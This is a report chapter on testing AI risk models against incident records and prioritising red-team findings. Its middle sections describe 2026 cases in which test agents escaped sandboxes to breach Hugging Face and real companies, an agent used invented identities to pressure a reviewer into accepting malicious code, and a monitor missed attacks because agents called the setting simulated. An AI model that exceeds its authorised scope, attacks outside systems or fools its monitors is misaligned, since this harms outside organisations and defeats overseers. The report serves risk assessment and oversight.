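Estimates like those in the last section rest on tests, forecasts and expert judgement. Records of real incidents provide an independent check. A few well-described cases can test whether a risk model links the right failures to the right harms. Checking the model's numerical estimates requires a count of cases and a rough idea of how many go unrecorded.

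Under the bank's fault tree, fraud requires either false advice or both a leak and a missing confirmation step. Suppose the bank investigates a fraud in which the assistant gave no false advice and did ask for confirmation, but the fraudster had taken over the customer's phone and confirmed the payment himself. This one case would show that the tree lacks a branch for phone takeover. A fraud that follows a predicted route is weaker evidence, because it shows that the route exists but not how often fraudsters use it.

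Fixing a vulnerability allows a stricter test of the predicted harm. The bank's analyst predicts that adding the confirmation step will cut frauds from ten a year to four. If the bank adds the step and counts four frauds the next year, that supports the prediction, because a count that low would happen only about 3% of the time if the step had no effect.

### What a record must contain

To test a claimed link between a vulnerability and an impact, an assessor needs records of both and of the steps between them.

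| Item in the record | What the assessor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The system, its version and the safeguards switched on | Tell whether it had the weakness that the red team found |
| The technical failure | Link the harm to a particular vulnerability |
| The order of events, and whatever stopped them | See which step of the pathway held or gave way |
| The harm, who suffered it and the evidence for it | Separate an impact from an alarming output |
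| What would probably have happened without the system | Estimate uplift |
| The dates of the event, its discovery and the report | Tell a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting |
| How the case came to light | Estimate how many similar cases stay hidden |

Public records seldom contain all the information needed to check a predicted harm against an incident. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains a well-known collection, the AI Incident Database. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, many of them news stories, and editors review them. One of the database's classification schemes has a field for the known technical failure, which this kind of check depends on most. But a news story about a fraud usually contains much more detail about the victim's loss than about the software.

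The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read the same reports and classify each incident by cause and type of risk. The model also scores the severity of ten kinds of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the tracker shows a confidence level for the classification. The AI Incident Database calls this a proof of concept, and TIME reported that nobody had fully validated it. The main problem is that even a better classifier couldn't recover a fact the reporter never had. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on seven years of work on the database, concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

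Developers have better evidence about their own services. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, for example, describes a criminal who used its coding assistant to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. A developer can read the conversations, so it can often tell which requests the model answered and which safeguards failed. However, it sees only the misuse that its monitoring catches, chooses which cases to publish, and may never learn what the user did with the answers. Developers also cannot monitor people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

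### Why counts mislead

An incident count doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out how much people use the system. A hundred reported failures could come from a system that fails often or from one that rarely fails but has a billion users. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that voluntary reporting introduces some sampling bias and that the quality of reports varies.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. This may be because they cause a lot of harm, but a fake video of a politician is also more likely to make the news than a wrong date in a summary. The share of incidents attributed to unreliable or incapable systems fell between 2021 and 2025, but the harm they cause could still have grown. For example, if reports of unreliable systems rose from 50 out of 100 to 80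 out of 400, their share would drop from 50% to 20% while their number grew by 60%.

Definitions also affect how many incidents are counted. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, property loss or infringement of rights. This definition fits the narrow meaning of impact but leaves out near misses, which show where the last control prevented harm. The same report found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

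### Eight reports against a forecast of 25

Suppose a risk model predicts 25 harmful events in a year, and a database lists eight. If every event reached the database, the prediction would be badly wrong, since it implies a probability below one in 10,000 of seeing eight or fewer. (This and the later figures assume that events are independent, so that counts follow a Poisson distribution.) But if only 30% of events reach the database, the eight reports imply a total of $8 / 0.3 \approx 27$, and the count doesn't refute the prediction.

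| Share of events reported | Total implied by eight reports | Reports to expect if 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 27 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 16 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 |

The eight reports are reasonably compatible with the forecast if the reporting rate is between about 14% and 63%. They don't confirm the forecast, because even if the assessor knew that the rate was exactly 30%, eight reports would fit an expected total anywhere from about 12 to 52.

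The forecaster has to estimate the reporting rate independently of the comparison, or they could make almost any prediction fit by choosing a convenient rate. One way is to check the database against a second list. Suppose an insurer knows of ten such events from its claims, and three of them are also in the database. The database then seems to include about 30% of events. With only ten claims, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the implied total number of events ranges from about 12 to 120.

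This method assumes that insured events are no more likely than others to reach the database. If large losses lead to both a claim and a news story, the overlap will be too big and the estimated total too small. The estimate also depends on whether AI caused the reported events. If two of the eight would have happened without AI, six remain, and the estimated total falls to 20.

### Breaches by AI agents in 2026

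A series of incidents in 2026 provides a better check on predicted harms than most news stories, because the organisations involved had recorded what their systems did. All involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each time, the agents were taking a hacking test and went beyond the targets they were supposed to attack.

The most widely reported breach hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July. The agents were meant to stay in an isolated environment, but Fortune (2026) reports that they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, an independent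 organisation that evaluates AI, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of its own test runs, which found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the case Anthropic initially judged most serious, Claude attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data across four runs. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything, so without the review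 these breaches might never have entered any incident database.

By early September, Anthropic had reported that the first search missed a fourth breach, from January, and that a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. It also revised its view of the cause. In July it had described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, or had recklessly taken harmful actions to complete the task.

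OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the breaches to misconfigured environments and dates them from April to July. It doesn't reflect Anthropic's later findings. An assessor who used the entry to test a claim about reckless agents would find no support for the claim. In a fault tree, the misconfiguration and the model's failure to stop belong under an AND gate, because either a closed network or a model that stopped when it saw signs of a real target would have prevented the breaches.

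Counts of people affected also need careful interpretation. The agent that Anthropic now finds most worrying, running on a model called Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it, so the number of installations may overstate the number of victims. One of these systems did leak a password, which the agent used to enter the company's live database.

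Adding up the developers' disclosures could count the same victim twice. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a real website during a test run by Irregular, the same outside firm whose environment was involved in Anthropic's breaches. That website also shared its name with a fictional target. Neither developer names the organisation, so a reader can't tell whether these are two victims or one.

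Earlier tests had found the general tendency but had not predicted breaches. The Decoder reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a study by the UK's AISI cheated on hacking tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI published the study on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in earlier models, but its checks before release did not predict anything this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

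### Tests on the live internet

In late July, AISI was running hacking exercises on simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

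Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance.

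The runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, Sol's run reused a login token that another developer's agent had left behind. Sol might have behaved differently if AISI had tested it alone.

AISI doesn't claim to know why the agents broke the rules. Faulty prompts led some agents to believe wrongly that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the rules in runs without that fault. Nobody had told them how they could use the internet. AISI was still publishing work on Mythos 5's motives in late October, so an incident record that settled on one cause in August would have been premature.

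The AI Incident Database records all of this as a single incident, number 1633. This is sensible, since AISI says the 19 actions cluster into a few connected behaviours. But the choice between counting one incident, ten runs or 19 actions matters a great deal for a risk model.

### A full simulation

In its next test, AISI simulated everything, including the people who maintain the software, so that outsiders were not at risk. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, would attack software outside its task without being asked, again with the developer's filters off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

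OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, had found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the security company Socket, reports that one OpenAI simulation recorded 34 serious flags for Astra over 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. Both results can be true, because Astra may behave better than Sol in most work and worse in the situation that AISI constructed. Which ranking matters more depends on how often users put an agent in that situation, and neither test measured that.

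### Why the rates have no common scale

| Evidence | What counts as a case | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation, Astra | A run with a completed attack | Simulated runs | 29.2% |
| Full simulation, Sol | The same | Simulated runs | 6.3% |
| Live internet, Mythos 5 | A run with any unsanctioned action | 43 runs | 21% |
| Live internet, Sol | The same | 35 runs | 3% |
| Hugging Face breach | An agent that joined the attack | About 1,200 agents | About 58% |
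| Anthropic's first three breaches | A run that broke into a real organisation | 141,006 runs | 0.004% |

The rates in the last column don't show that real life is safer than the simulation, or that the Hugging Face agents were the most dangerous. The 58% describes one event in which agents could read each other's messages, so it is closer to a single observation than to 1,200. The 0.004% is a share of runs that could have reached the internet, and nobody has published how many did or how many of those gave the agent a reason to go looking. Dividing all seven known runs, including the one from January, by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would give a rate nearly 3,000 times lower, even though Claude's behavior would be the same.

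Even Sol's two rates from AISI aren't comparable. The live count includes lesser acts, such as registering accounts with outside services, while the simulated count includes only completed attacks. If "completed" means that malicious code got in, every model's live rate would be zero by that standard. Sol's live rate is also based on only one case in 35, so it could be anything from 0.1% to 15%.

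Small changes in conditions can also change the rates substantially. Anthropic replayed the attack on the real company, starting just before the model acted. In the unaltered replays, the model interacted with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero, so the rate from any one version would be a poor guide to the others.

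Simulated results are harder to interpret because the agent may correctly believe that nothing is real. In a simulated exercise based on the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer Claude models did so in 31% and 33%. In every run with such an action, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates at face value, partly because the program running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so an assessor can't dismiss the simulated results just because the model called the situation fake.

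The results are more useful as evidence about different steps of one pathway. The simulation helps estimate how often an agent will attack when it has an opportunity and a motive. AISI's live tests show which controls stopped the attempts, and the breaches show what happens when no control stops an attack. There is still no figure for exposure, the number of runs a year in which a capable agent has open access and a task it can't finish by permitted means.

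The incidents can show whether a risk model leaves out a cause of harm. SaferAI's cyber models start with a criminal or a state that misuses AI, but in these breaches nobody intended to attack the victims. A complete model of cyber risk from AI would also need to include harm caused by developers' and evaluators' own tests.

### Back-testing a risk model

Back-testing means comparing a model's earlier predictions with what happened later. It gives the model a fair trial only if the forecaster fixes the terms before seeing the outcome. For breaches by agents, an entry might read:

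- **Prediction:** between two and nine breaches in 2027, with 80% confidence.
- **Event:** an AI agent under test gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.
- **Unit:** one organisation counts once, however many runs or agents took part.
- **Sources:** developers' disclosures and the AI Incident Database, as they stand on 30 September 2028.
- **Reporting rate:** 50%, with a plausible range from 20% to 80%.
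- **Disputed cases:** two people who didn't build the model decide them separately.

The entry also has to state whether the range covers all breaches or only reported ones. If it covers all breaches, the forecaster multiplies the range by the reporting rate before comparing it with reported incidents.

The nine-month wait allows for breaches that are discovered late. Anthropic found the January breach in August, and anyone who checked a January-to-April forecast at the end of June would have counted none of Anthropic's breaches from those months. The total also depends on the rule about units. Under the rule used here, the disclosures described above amount to at most six breaches, because AISI's 19 actions add none and the 700 agents at Hugging Face add one.

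The assumed reporting rate can determine which of two models fits the data better, so a forecaster who sets it after seeing the incident count can choose the result. Suppose one model predicts 25 events, another predicts ten, and the database again lists eight. If 30% of events are reported, the models imply 7.5 and 3 reports, and a count of eight is about 17 times as probable under the first model. If 80% are reported, they imply 20 and 8 reports, and the same count is about 100 times as probable under the second.

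When the number of incidents differs from the forecast, the assessor has to work out which term to revise, and she can't tell from the total alone. A model that assumes twice the true number of attempts and half the true success rate will predict the right number of incidents, but its forecast will be wrong once a new safeguard changes one of the two. She can find errors that cancel out by also recording predictions for each step, such as attempts, successes and losses per success. Jackson and colleagues note that observed incidents can update a Bayesian network just as red-team findings can.

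A low incident count may also mean that people acted on the warning. Since the summer, Anthropic has introduced monitors that stop a test when an agent unexpectedly reaches the internet, and AISI has said it will restrict internet access in its exercises. If breaches fall in 2027, a forecast made in June 2026 could look too high even if it was reasonable at the time. The forecaster should record the controls she assumed, and rerun the model with the controls actually in place before judging the forecast.

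Monitoring can distort incident counts too. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of Mythos 5's attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. A developer whose monitor read the reasoning might therefore have recorded too few incidents.

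It is almost impossible to back-test the overall predicted risk of a rare disaster. If the predicted chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90%. If the prediction is 0.1% a year, that chance is 99%, so ten years without a catastrophe barely distinguish the two predictions. The earlier steps towards a disaster happen often enough to check. An assessor could predict how many agents will try to plant malicious code in a year and how many reviewers will refuse it, then compare both figures with the records. This requires organisations to report failed attempts, as AISI did.

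## Using findings to set priorities and make decisions

An organisation usually has to respond to an incident, but it can more easily ignore a red-team finding because the flaw hasn't harmed anyone yet. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, mitigate it and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems. It describes red-teaming without this follow-up as "merely a performative exercise".

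### One leak, from report to review

Suppose a tester asks the bank's assistant about an account that isn't hers. On the fourth attempt it gives her the customer's address and latest payments. With invented figures, the finding might go through the bank's programme like this:

1. **Record.** The tester saves the conversation, the version and the settings the same day.
2. **Reproduce.** A colleague repeats the attempt 200 times on the version that customers use and reads every answer. Twelve contain private details, a rate of 6% (95% interval about 3% to 10%).
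3. **Link to a pathway.** An analyst matches the leak to the starting failure in the bank's event tree.
4. **Estimate.** Logs suggest that 5,000 conversations a year involve someone asking about another person's account. At 6%, that makes 300 leaks, of which six end in fraud. At $5,000 each, the frauds cost $30,000 a year.
5. **Assign an owner.** The head of customer accounts takes the finding, with a deadline and the authority to change the login software.
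6. **Treat.** Ordinary software now checks the login before the assistant can fetch any account data.
7. **Retest.** The red team repeats the 200 attempts, and also sends 200 routine requests from logged-in customers to see whether the assistant still answers them.
8. **Review.** The owner reopens the finding on a set date, or sooner if the system changes.

Even if all 200 repeated attempts fail, the leak rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 75 leaks a year. The bank would need about 1,500 failed attempts in a row to show by testing alone that there would be fewer than ten leaks a year. But the login check is ordinary code that an engineer can read, so the bank doesn't have to rely on testing alone. If it had instead trained the model to disclose less, the test results would be most of the evidence.

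Practitioners often prefer to fix the software around the model. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), a report by the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. One interviewee said that the way to fix a flaw in a model is often to change how the model connects to the rest of the system. Another, who trains models, said that the people who know how to reduce harm work far upstream of the product, while those with the power to do it work downstream. For the bank, the owner should therefore be someone who can change the assistant, even if the weakness is in a model that another company built.

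Closing the finding doesn't remove the underlying weakness. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that many AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, and recommend recording each vulnerability as a class, with specific attacks as separate entries under it. The bank would close the entry for this leak but keep the class entry, "the model gives data to the wrong person", open. If the assistant later gets access to mortgage records, the next red team can use the open entry to decide what to try.

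### What the record needs

| Field | Entry for the leak |
|---|---|
| System and version | The live assistant, with the model version and instructions in use that day |
| Conditions | User not logged in, writing in English, knows the customer's name |
| Attempts | First success on the fourth; 12 of 200 when repeated |
| Counting rule | Any private detail counts; a person read every answer |
| Access | The public chat window, with no inside knowledge |
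| Existing controls | Output filter on; payment confirmation works in 14 cases out of 20 |
| People exposed | 400,000 account holders; about 5,000 relevant conversations a year |
| Pathway and harm | Loss of privacy for the customer; fraud if the confirmation step also fails |
| Confidence | High that the leak is real; low that strangers succeed as often as testers |
| Owner and deadline | Head of customer accounts, 30 days |
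| Treatment and retest | Login check; result of the 200 repeated attempts and the 200 routine requests |
| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model, instructions, tools or login |

Some of these fields match questions that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proposes for red-teaming exercises. The questions cover which version the testers used, which guardrails were on, whether the testers' resources were like a real adversary's, who will put the fix in place and how anyone will know that it works. The list also includes what level of risk is acceptable, a question to ask before the exercise, when nobody has a result to defend.

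Confidence that a failure can occur and confidence in its estimated rate need separate entries, because a finding can prove that the failure is possible while giving almost no information about how often it happens. The expiry date applies to both the estimate and the fix. If it passes without a retest, the status should change to "unknown", because a record that still lists "6%" or "fixed" two model versions later would mislead anyone who relied on it.

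### Severity and the chance of exploitation

The leak will be one of many findings, so the bank has to decide what to fix first. Computer security has two widely used scores for this, both maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. An AI-specific score builds on one of them.

| Score | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | Severity, from 0 to 10: how easily an attacker can use a flaw and what it does to the system | In its base score, whether anyone will attack and how many people depend on the system |
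| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days | The damage |
| AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) | Severity, adjusted for features of an AI agent such as autonomy, memory and use of tools | Mostly the same things as CVSS |

Under CVSS version 3.1, the bank's leak would score 5.3 if the assessor considers the loss of confidentiality limited and 7.5 if total. The base score would be the same whether the leak affected ten customers or ten million. EPSS would not score the leak because it covers only software vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue.

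AIVSS is a project of OWASP, a software security non-profit. Version 0.5 (2025) gives an agent up to ten points for its features, averages that with the flaw's CVSS score, and makes a small adjustment for known exploitation. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in a simple agent with two points comes out at 5.9, while a 5.3 flaw in a very autonomous agent with nine points comes out at about 7.2. That order may be right, since a small error can do more damage in an autonomous agent. But if an agent's points are the same for all of its flaws, averaging halves the gaps between their scores and leaves their order unchanged. AIVSS might help a company choose which of its agents to work on, but it would hardly help the bank rank the findings on its one assistant.

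Severity alone is a poor guide to which software flaws attackers will exploit. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found signs of exploitation for 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. FIRST has compared two rules for choosing which flaws to fix, using 139,473 flaws published by 1 October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them over the next 30 days.

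| Rule | Flaws selected | Of these, exploited | Exploited flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 (4%) | 686 |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 (65%) | 1,417 |

The EPSS rule selects about one-twentieth as many flaws as the rule of fixing everything above a CVSS score of 7, and attackers exploit most of the flaws it selects. But it misses twice as many exploited flaws, so the few organisations that could fix everything above 7 would be safer doing that.

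### Does the 6% carry over to AI?

There are several reasons to doubt that attackers will also ignore about 94% of AI red-team findings. Some suggest the share will be higher, and others suggest it will be lower.

The biggest problem is deciding what to count. A CVE entry usually describes one flaw in one product, but an automated red team may produce 1,000 successful prompts that all exploit the same weakness. If attackers ever use five of them, the exploited share is 0.5% of prompts but 100% of weaknesses. Recording weaknesses separately from the prompts that exploit them would at least make clear which share someone means.

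Exploiting a software flaw often takes working code and a target that hasn't installed the patch. Many attacks on chatbots need only a message that anyone can copy, so attackers could well exploit a larger share of chatbot weaknesses than of software flaws. These attacks are also harder to detect. Security companies watch networks for traces of known attacks, but a manipulative request to a chatbot can look like ordinary conversation, and usually only the provider can see it. For failures that need no attacker, such as bad financial advice, exposure is a better measure than the chance of exploitation.

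As with software flaws, attackers will probably never use many of the severe findings on a long list, and severity scores won't identify the ones they will use. EPSS can identify them better because its developers have years of records of which flaws attackers used. No comparable public dataset seems to exist for AI weaknesses, though large developers could assemble part of one from their own logs. Until one exists, assessors have to estimate the chance of exploitation from the money and effort an attack would take and the attacker's motives, and they should state how uncertain their estimates are.

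### Capability thresholds and harm thresholds

Scores help teams decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The decision to release a system is separate, and developers of the most advanced models usually base it on thresholds set in advance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three companies.

OpenAI uses capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. A model counts as "High" if, for example, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a harm threshold, because it applies when a model gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's if few attackers could get hold of it. Anthropic's policy once listed cyber attacks as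 a risk without setting a threshold, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

A capability threshold is easier to check before release than a harm threshold because it requires only a test, not estimates of attackers, attempts and damage. But a harm threshold is closer to what people care about. Anterola and colleagues would use expected harm to help set the capability threshold, and then test for the capability.

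Under one proposed minimum standard, safeguards would become compulsory once a model, given a fixed computing budget, can complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. Earlier models had never completed the attack. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten in the more recent of two evaluations.

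To prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, known as Clopper–Pearson, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One completed run in ten gives a lower end of 0.25%, so a single success is still enough to meet the requirement. That may be sensible for a dangerous capability, but the result then depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs and staying below the threshold. With 50 runs, the chance falls to 8%.

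The harm calculation shows how much depends on who gets access. Anterola and colleagues multiply the extra harm expected under public access by an exposure factor for each kind of release:

$$\Delta H_r = s_r \cdot \Delta H_{\text{public}}$$

Here $s_r$ is 1 for public access through a developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download. Based on worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, the estimated extra harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion. To reduce this to below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public level.

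The researchers acknowledge that these inputs are their own guesses, and their total assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. They consider one conclusion robust, that public access exceeds the $1 billion benchmark. It holds over a wide range of inputs, but mainly because the benchmark is so low. A billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any tool that noticeably helps criminals would exceed it. The benchmark comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year of attacks worldwide. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. A regulator would need a better benchmark, perhaps a percentage increase over the baseline.

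They found the evidence on biological misuse too thin to propose a number, and they say their cyber threshold should not be the only basis for release decisions. A formal threshold matters less than it might seem, as the two models from April show. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, yet it restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. The formal threshold made OpenAI's decision easier to predict and check, but Anthropic's decision was at least as cautious.

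### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one of the few official documents that call for both kinds of evidence from developers. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the most advanced models.

Measure 3.3 of the Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm, building on written scenarios. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number, a word such as "moderate", or a cell in a matrix. Under the Code, developers should then define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates to those definitions.

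The Code requires developers to use methods that are at least "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't say which methods qualify and that experts haven't agreed on this either. A developer could therefore submit anything from a full simulation to a one-word rating and claim to comply. Requiring numbers now might produce false precision because the cyber models are so uncertain. A more modest rule would require the developer to name the pathway, give a range for each step and state which red-team results it used there. A regulator could check these details even if the overall risk estimate were unreliable.

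### How developers use red-team results

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it repeated jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, then ran new automated attacks. Repeating old attacks applies the retest step of the bank's workflow to each new model. It can show that an old fix still works, but the developer could have trained the model against those attacks. The new attacks are therefore better evidence of how the model will handle attackers who try something else.

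OpenAI says the safeguards it was testing combine refusals trained into the model, classifiers that detect abuse, and later detection of people who misuse it. Users the company flags as potentially high-risk get more cautious refusals from the model. An assessor would have to estimate the risk from flagged and unflagged users separately, because a success rate for one group doesn't apply to the other.

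Capability tests often support a classification rather than an estimate. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk as a precaution, while saying it lacked definitive evidence. They also quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company found it hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's separate risk reports come closer to a risk assessment because they set out an argument from evidence to an overall level of risk. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its own models, Anthropic described the risk in words, as very low but not completely negligible.

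In these examples, red-team results and capability tests help show that a safeguard works or that a model belongs in a category. The developers don't multiply them by exposure and damage, partly because nobody has good figures for either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how a worse result would have changed the conclusion.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has twice changed its plans for Astra because of test results. In August 2026, based on internal evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of its cyber scale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It released the model in September after confirming the classification. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra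 debuts* (2026) reports that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

The second decision went further. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

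OpenAI probably didn't need a precise estimate of harm to make this decision. Suppose that a delay costs $100 million and that a serious breach by the model would do $5 billion of damage. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a breach by more than two percentage points. Someone who thinks the reduction is five points and someone who thinks it is 30 should both wait, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. After OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, few people would have argued that the reduction was less than two points.

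An organisation can also decide by rule. If it has promised to release only models that reliably stay within their scope, a model that fails a test of this isn't ready, regardless of how much harm the failure is expected to cause. This helps because a team under pressure to launch can find reasons to lower its estimate of harm more easily than it can dispute a failed test.

But a rule still depends on an earlier judgement about harm. "Reliably" might mean one violation in 1,000 tasks or one in a million, and the right figure depends on how many tasks users will run and how much harm a violation does. At ten million tasks a day, one in a million still means ten violations a day. That may be acceptable if they are unnecessary file downloads, but not if they are attacks on other companies. OpenAI will need to estimate both the number of violations and their harm to decide when a repaired model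 is good enough and which internal uses can continue until then.

### Attackers first, or the whole system?

Every programme also has to decide what to test next. Sinha and colleagues would start by profiling realistic attackers, including their goals, resources and usual methods, and imitating them. The team would then concentrate on vulnerabilities that are both high-risk and likely to be exploited. Majumdar and colleagues would start earlier and more broadly, by asking whether the organisation needs AI for the task and how the system could fail the people it affects. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want teams to ask critical questions at each.

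Both papers say that AI red teams concentrate too much on the model, and both propose borrowing from computer security. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. All of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, but the AI papers left out early stages such as agreeing the scope with the system's owner.

The two approaches differ mainly in how a team should spend limited time. At the bank, a team that starts from attackers would soon imitate a fraudster and find the leak and the missing confirmation. It could easily overlook the assistant's mistaken payments and poor advice, because neither involves an attacker. A team that starts from the wider system would list those harms and might ask why a chatbot can make payments at all. Removing that ability would close the route from leak to fraud without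 any jailbreak testing. But this team could also spend a month on seven stages of questions without finding the leak.

Sinha and colleagues answer one version of the objection, that AI differs too much from other software for the methods of computer security to fit. They reply that attackers take the easiest route and don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or in the code around it. This is convincing for attacks, but it doesn't help with harms that have no attacker, though they do tell teams to consult psychologists and other specialists when a test covers wider social harms. Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically.

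In the breaches of 2026, the agents under test carried out the attacks, which a programme built only on profiles of outside attackers would not cover. Profiles based on past attacks also tend to miss new kinds of threat. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk at the time, but that this could change, and compared such systems to insider threats.

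Neither paper tests its approach against the other's. For most organisations, it seems better to start with a short review of the wider system, because this takes days and shows which harms depend on an attacker. Most of the budget for those harms can then go to imitating attackers. If a system's main risk is clearly crime, as with a tool that finds software flaws, the review could be very brief.

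### The charge of security theater

One criticism of red-teaming is that it reassures people without making them safer. Feffer and colleagues concluded in a 2024 paper that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater". They examined six exercises, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half published examples of their findings, and details of the fixes were often missing. Testers with little time tended to look for the harms that were easiest to produce.

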